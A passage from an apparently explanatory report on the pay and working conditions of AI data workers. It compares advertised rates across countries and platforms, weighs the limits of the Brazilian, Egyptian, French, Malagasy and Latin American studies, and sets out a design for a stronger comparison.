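| Arabic speaker | $30 | People worldwide |
| Korean speaker | $30 | People worldwide |
| Clinician | $130 | People in Mexico |
| Clinician | From £130 | People in the United Kingdom |
| Biologist | $45–90 | People in Argentina, the United Arab Emirates and 50 other countries; the work is in English |
| Programmer | Up to $100 | People in 16 countries, including Argentina and Brazil |

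Two hours of the Arabic work would pay more than the average Egyptian respondent earned on platforms in a month in 2024. Arabic and Korean speakers get the same rate, although wages are much higher in South Korea than in Egypt. So for some jobs, an employer sets one rate for the whole world. The British job for clinicians pays more than the one paid in dollars, because the two rates are the same number but a pound is worth more than a dollar.

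The programming job is closed to people in Africa, Asia, Venezuela and France, whatever their skills. Specialist work will help the countries in these studies only if employers hire there, and a few advertisements cannot show how often they do. ARI expects Indian companies in particular to meet the growing demand for specialised data.

Country explains only part of the difference in pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms that advertise the same kind of work. For law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Welo Data's was $12, partly because they hire in different countries. Among jobs open to US residents, the lowest platform median was $24, so the ratio was half as large. But in the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for jobs open to US residents, compared with 3.8 times for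 all jobs. The differences that remain within one country may exist because jobs in the same category require different qualifications.

These figures don't show that simpler data work has disappeared. Job boards don't usually advertise two-cent tasks on Microworkers or jobs at Chinese labelling bases, and an advertised hourly rate doesn't establish how much a worker earns in a month. There is better evidence of decline in particular places, such as the county centres in China, and of new demand for robot data in others.

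Casilli and colleagues found that AI producers recruit people who have few good alternatives. This may now be true of specialists as well as earlier data workers. According to bianet, the specialists include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who face a very poor job market. A lawyer in New York earns far more per hour than an engineer in Caracas, but neither knows whether there will be work next week.

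### Limits of the country studies

Nobody has a list of all data workers from which to draw a random sample. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that the size and make-up of platform populations are unknown, so the idea of a representative sample hardly applies. The survey found that 64% of Brazilian respondents were women, but this figure may hold only for workers who use Microworkers and answer long questionnaires, rather than for all of Brazil's data workers.

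The choice of platform can change a survey's results. In Egypt, Raymond and colleagues collected 490 full or partial responses from Microworkers over about four months, and 458 from Clickworker in just over two weeks. If they had left the Clickworker survey open as long as the Microworkers one, Clickworker users might have dominated the sample, and UHRS would probably have looked even more important. The Brazilian questionnaire ran only on Microworkers, and the French one ran only on a local platform.

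The studies also come from different years. The French fieldwork began in 2018, the main Malagasy and Spanish-language surveys ended in 2022, and the Brazilian and Egyptian questionnaires followed in 2023 and 2024. The pandemic began and ChatGPT was released during this period. Differences between the French and Egyptian findings could therefore reflect changes between 2018 and 2024 rather than differences between the countries.

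The methods differ as well. Researchers watched people work in Madagascar and China but mostly relied on questionnaires and video calls in Latin America. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro and colleagues say that such differences rule out strict comparisons between countries, so they use each country to illustrate one aspect of the market and then set the cases side by side. Casilli and colleagues, who draw on much of the same fieldwork, call their work "a comparative study". Tubaro and colleagues' more cautious description is better, except for the three Latin American countries, where the researchers used nearly the same questionnaire.

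Many of these studies also share authors. Casilli and Tubaro worked on the research in France, Madagascar, Latin America and Egypt. They also wrote the report *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) with Milagros Miceli, who co-wrote the study of the Buenos Aires firm. This overlap has let researchers reuse questions across countries. But if the group's categories or ways of finding workers are misleading, the same error could appear in every country.

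Funding is another reason to want independent checks. The Left group in the European Parliament supported the European report, and the French trade union Force Ouvrière helped to fund the research in France. Both organisations have political reasons to be interested in poor working conditions, though this does not make the findings wrong. Researchers with commercial funding would also have interests.

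Other teams have confirmed some of the main findings. Pidoux and colleagues, working with African moderators, also found that employment contracts often fail to provide security. The ILO survey by Berg and colleagues found low pay and highly educated workers on five platforms. These findings deserve more confidence than those that depend on one survey, such as the high share of women among workers in Brazil. The two publications based on the same 948 Egyptians do not count as separate confirmation.

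### What a stronger comparison would hold constant

The main difficulty is to separate the effect of a country from the effect of the working arrangement. If *D* is the difference in job security between staff at a Malagasy firm and workers on a French platform, then in the simplest case

*D = (Madagascar − France) + (firm − platform)*.

A single value of *D* cannot show how much comes from each part. Researchers would need to study firm employees and platform workers in both countries. They could then compare the two groups within Madagascar, and compare firms in Madagascar with firms in France. Some problems would remain, since people who choose an office job may differ from those who prefer to work at home.

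To study platform work, researchers could post the same questionnaire in French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic on Clickworker or a similar site during the same weeks. They would ask about the same kind of task and count unpaid searching, transfer fees and delays the same way everywhere. To study firms, they could look at one company with offices in several countries. They should also seek payment records like those Posada and colleagues obtained from Remotasks.

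The survey by Berg and colleagues is the closest model. A new version would need many more African respondents and languages besides English. It should also set a minimum number of respondents for each country and platform, so that no regional average depends on a few dozen people. To count data workers, Raymond and colleagues recommend adding questions to censuses and other official statistics, in cooperation with the ILO. Researchers could then compare their samples with the whole population of data workers.

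Many clients go to France for French speech or to Egypt for Arabic, so a survey that used only identical image tasks would miss one reason these countries have data workers. A good study would include one task that anyone can do, such as outlining cars, and one that requires local knowledge. If Egyptians earned as much as French workers for the local task but much less for outlining cars, their language would be giving them bargaining power that they otherwise lack.
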